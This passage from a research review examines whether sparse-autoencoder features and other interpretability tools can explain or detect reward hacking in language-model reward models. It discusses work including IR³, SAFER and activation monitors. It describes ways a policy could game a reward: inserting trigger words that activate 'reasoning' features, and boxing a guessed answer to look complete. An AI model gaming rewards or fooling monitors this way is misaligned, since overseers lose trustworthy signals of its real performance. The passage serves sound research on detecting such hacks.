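Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why a feature might latch on to something simple. Suppose reasoning always comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a part of size b that varies across n directions. A sparsity penalty of strength λ removes small activations, and spreading the varied part over more directions makes each activation smaller. In their simplified model, the share of the varied part that survives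 is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

If λ is half of b, this is 48% for 16 directions and 5% for 64. The cue survives much more easily because it lies in a single direction.

They tested the idea on features that were much more active in reasoning than in ordinary text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that activated it most into ordinary text. This noticeably activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model and data. Gemini 3 Pro then looked for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features, by writing ordinary text that activated them and rewording reasoning so that it no longer activated them. None of the 248 passed this test.

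That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a useful but imperfect feature might also fail such a search. Ma and colleagues did not test the search on features known to be sound. They also note that reasoning could be spread across many features. The inserted words are more worrying for reward hacking, because a policy can also insert words.

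### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how a reward can produce a misleading label. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, labelled them good and bad reasoning, and trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it read them. They used a silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the two groups. The score is 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones.

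With all 16,384 features, the separation score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the features that differed between the groups and plotted the solutions in two dimensions. The second score is inflated because they chose features that separate the groups and then measured the separation on the same solutions, so the plot alone is not good evidence that the autoencoder found features for good reasoning.

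The groups also differed in simpler ways. Of the good solutions, 99% put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All of the good solutions closed their reasoning section, while 17% of the bad ones did not. The good ones were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. The table shows how well simple classifiers could tell the groups apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

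| Information available to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.84 |
| Words and phrases, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.60 |

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track solution completeness, meaning whether the model produced a finished, well-formed answer. An engineer who trusted the label "good reasoning" and increased the features' weight might therefore reward a policy for putting a guess in the final-answer box.

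The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The score of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20, and the words still separated the groups almost as well without the formatting. Vocabulary or subject matter may therefore explain more than completeness. The broader warning holds either way, because a classifier given only the words can separate the groups without assessing whether the reasoning is valid.

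A generic autoencoder that had never seen these solutions failed to separate the groups, scoring 0.02 even after selection. The 0.79 therefore depended on training with the chosen solutions. Nagilla and colleagues have not tested whether sorting them by reward mattered. They leave to future work the necessary comparison with an autoencoder trained on unsorted solutions of the same kind.

Neither IR³ nor SAFER compares its feature labels with simple text features. For IR³, investigators could check whether a feature called "hedging" predicts hacked answers any better than their length and a count of hedging words.

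### What the opaque model keeps and the explanation loses

Explaining a reward afterwards lets a team keep its existing reward model and doesn't require a list of conditions in advance. IR³ doesn't even need access to the reward model. Its repairs by reinforcement learning take roughly 20 to 50 GPU-hours for a policy with 7 billion parameters, and method D takes 5 to 10.

Reading features out of an opaque reward gives less certainty than using a reward model that is interpretable by design. A person who reads a reward tree's most likely leaf or SARM's final sum sees the terms that produce the score. IR³'s features approximate a network that itself approximates the reward, so the absence of a length feature doesn't prove that the reward model ignored length. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) feeds an autoencoder's approximation back into the language model and compares the outputs.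 This test can reveal that the features miss something, but it can't confirm that they are named correctly.

Beigi and colleagues reconstructed five rewards, including ArmoRM. They could have checked whether IR³'s features corresponded to ArmoRM's named attributes and their weights, but they report only how well the total scores agreed.

A repair also lasts longer if it changes the reward. When an engineer corrects a rule in a tree, every policy trained on that tree afterwards gets the corrected reward. IR³ changes the policy instead, so a new policy trained on the original reward model could learn the same hack again.

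The methods differ in how much the investigator must know beforehand. IR³ needs examples of the hack, and its creators acknowledge that this limits its use against unexpected ones. Song and colleagues need labelled steps, and *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its detector on known hacks and normal answers. SAFER needs only a topic and preference data. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looks for general concepts such as taking shortcuts and deceiving an evaluator, using 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding for each concept. Such a detector might recognise a new hack if the hack involves one of those concepts.

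IR³ might also reveal an unexpected fault, as Kalra and Brown's Beam Rider tree did, because its list of features and weights exists before the investigator supplies any hacked examples. Beigi and colleagues did not test whether people who don't know about a hack could find it by reading that list.
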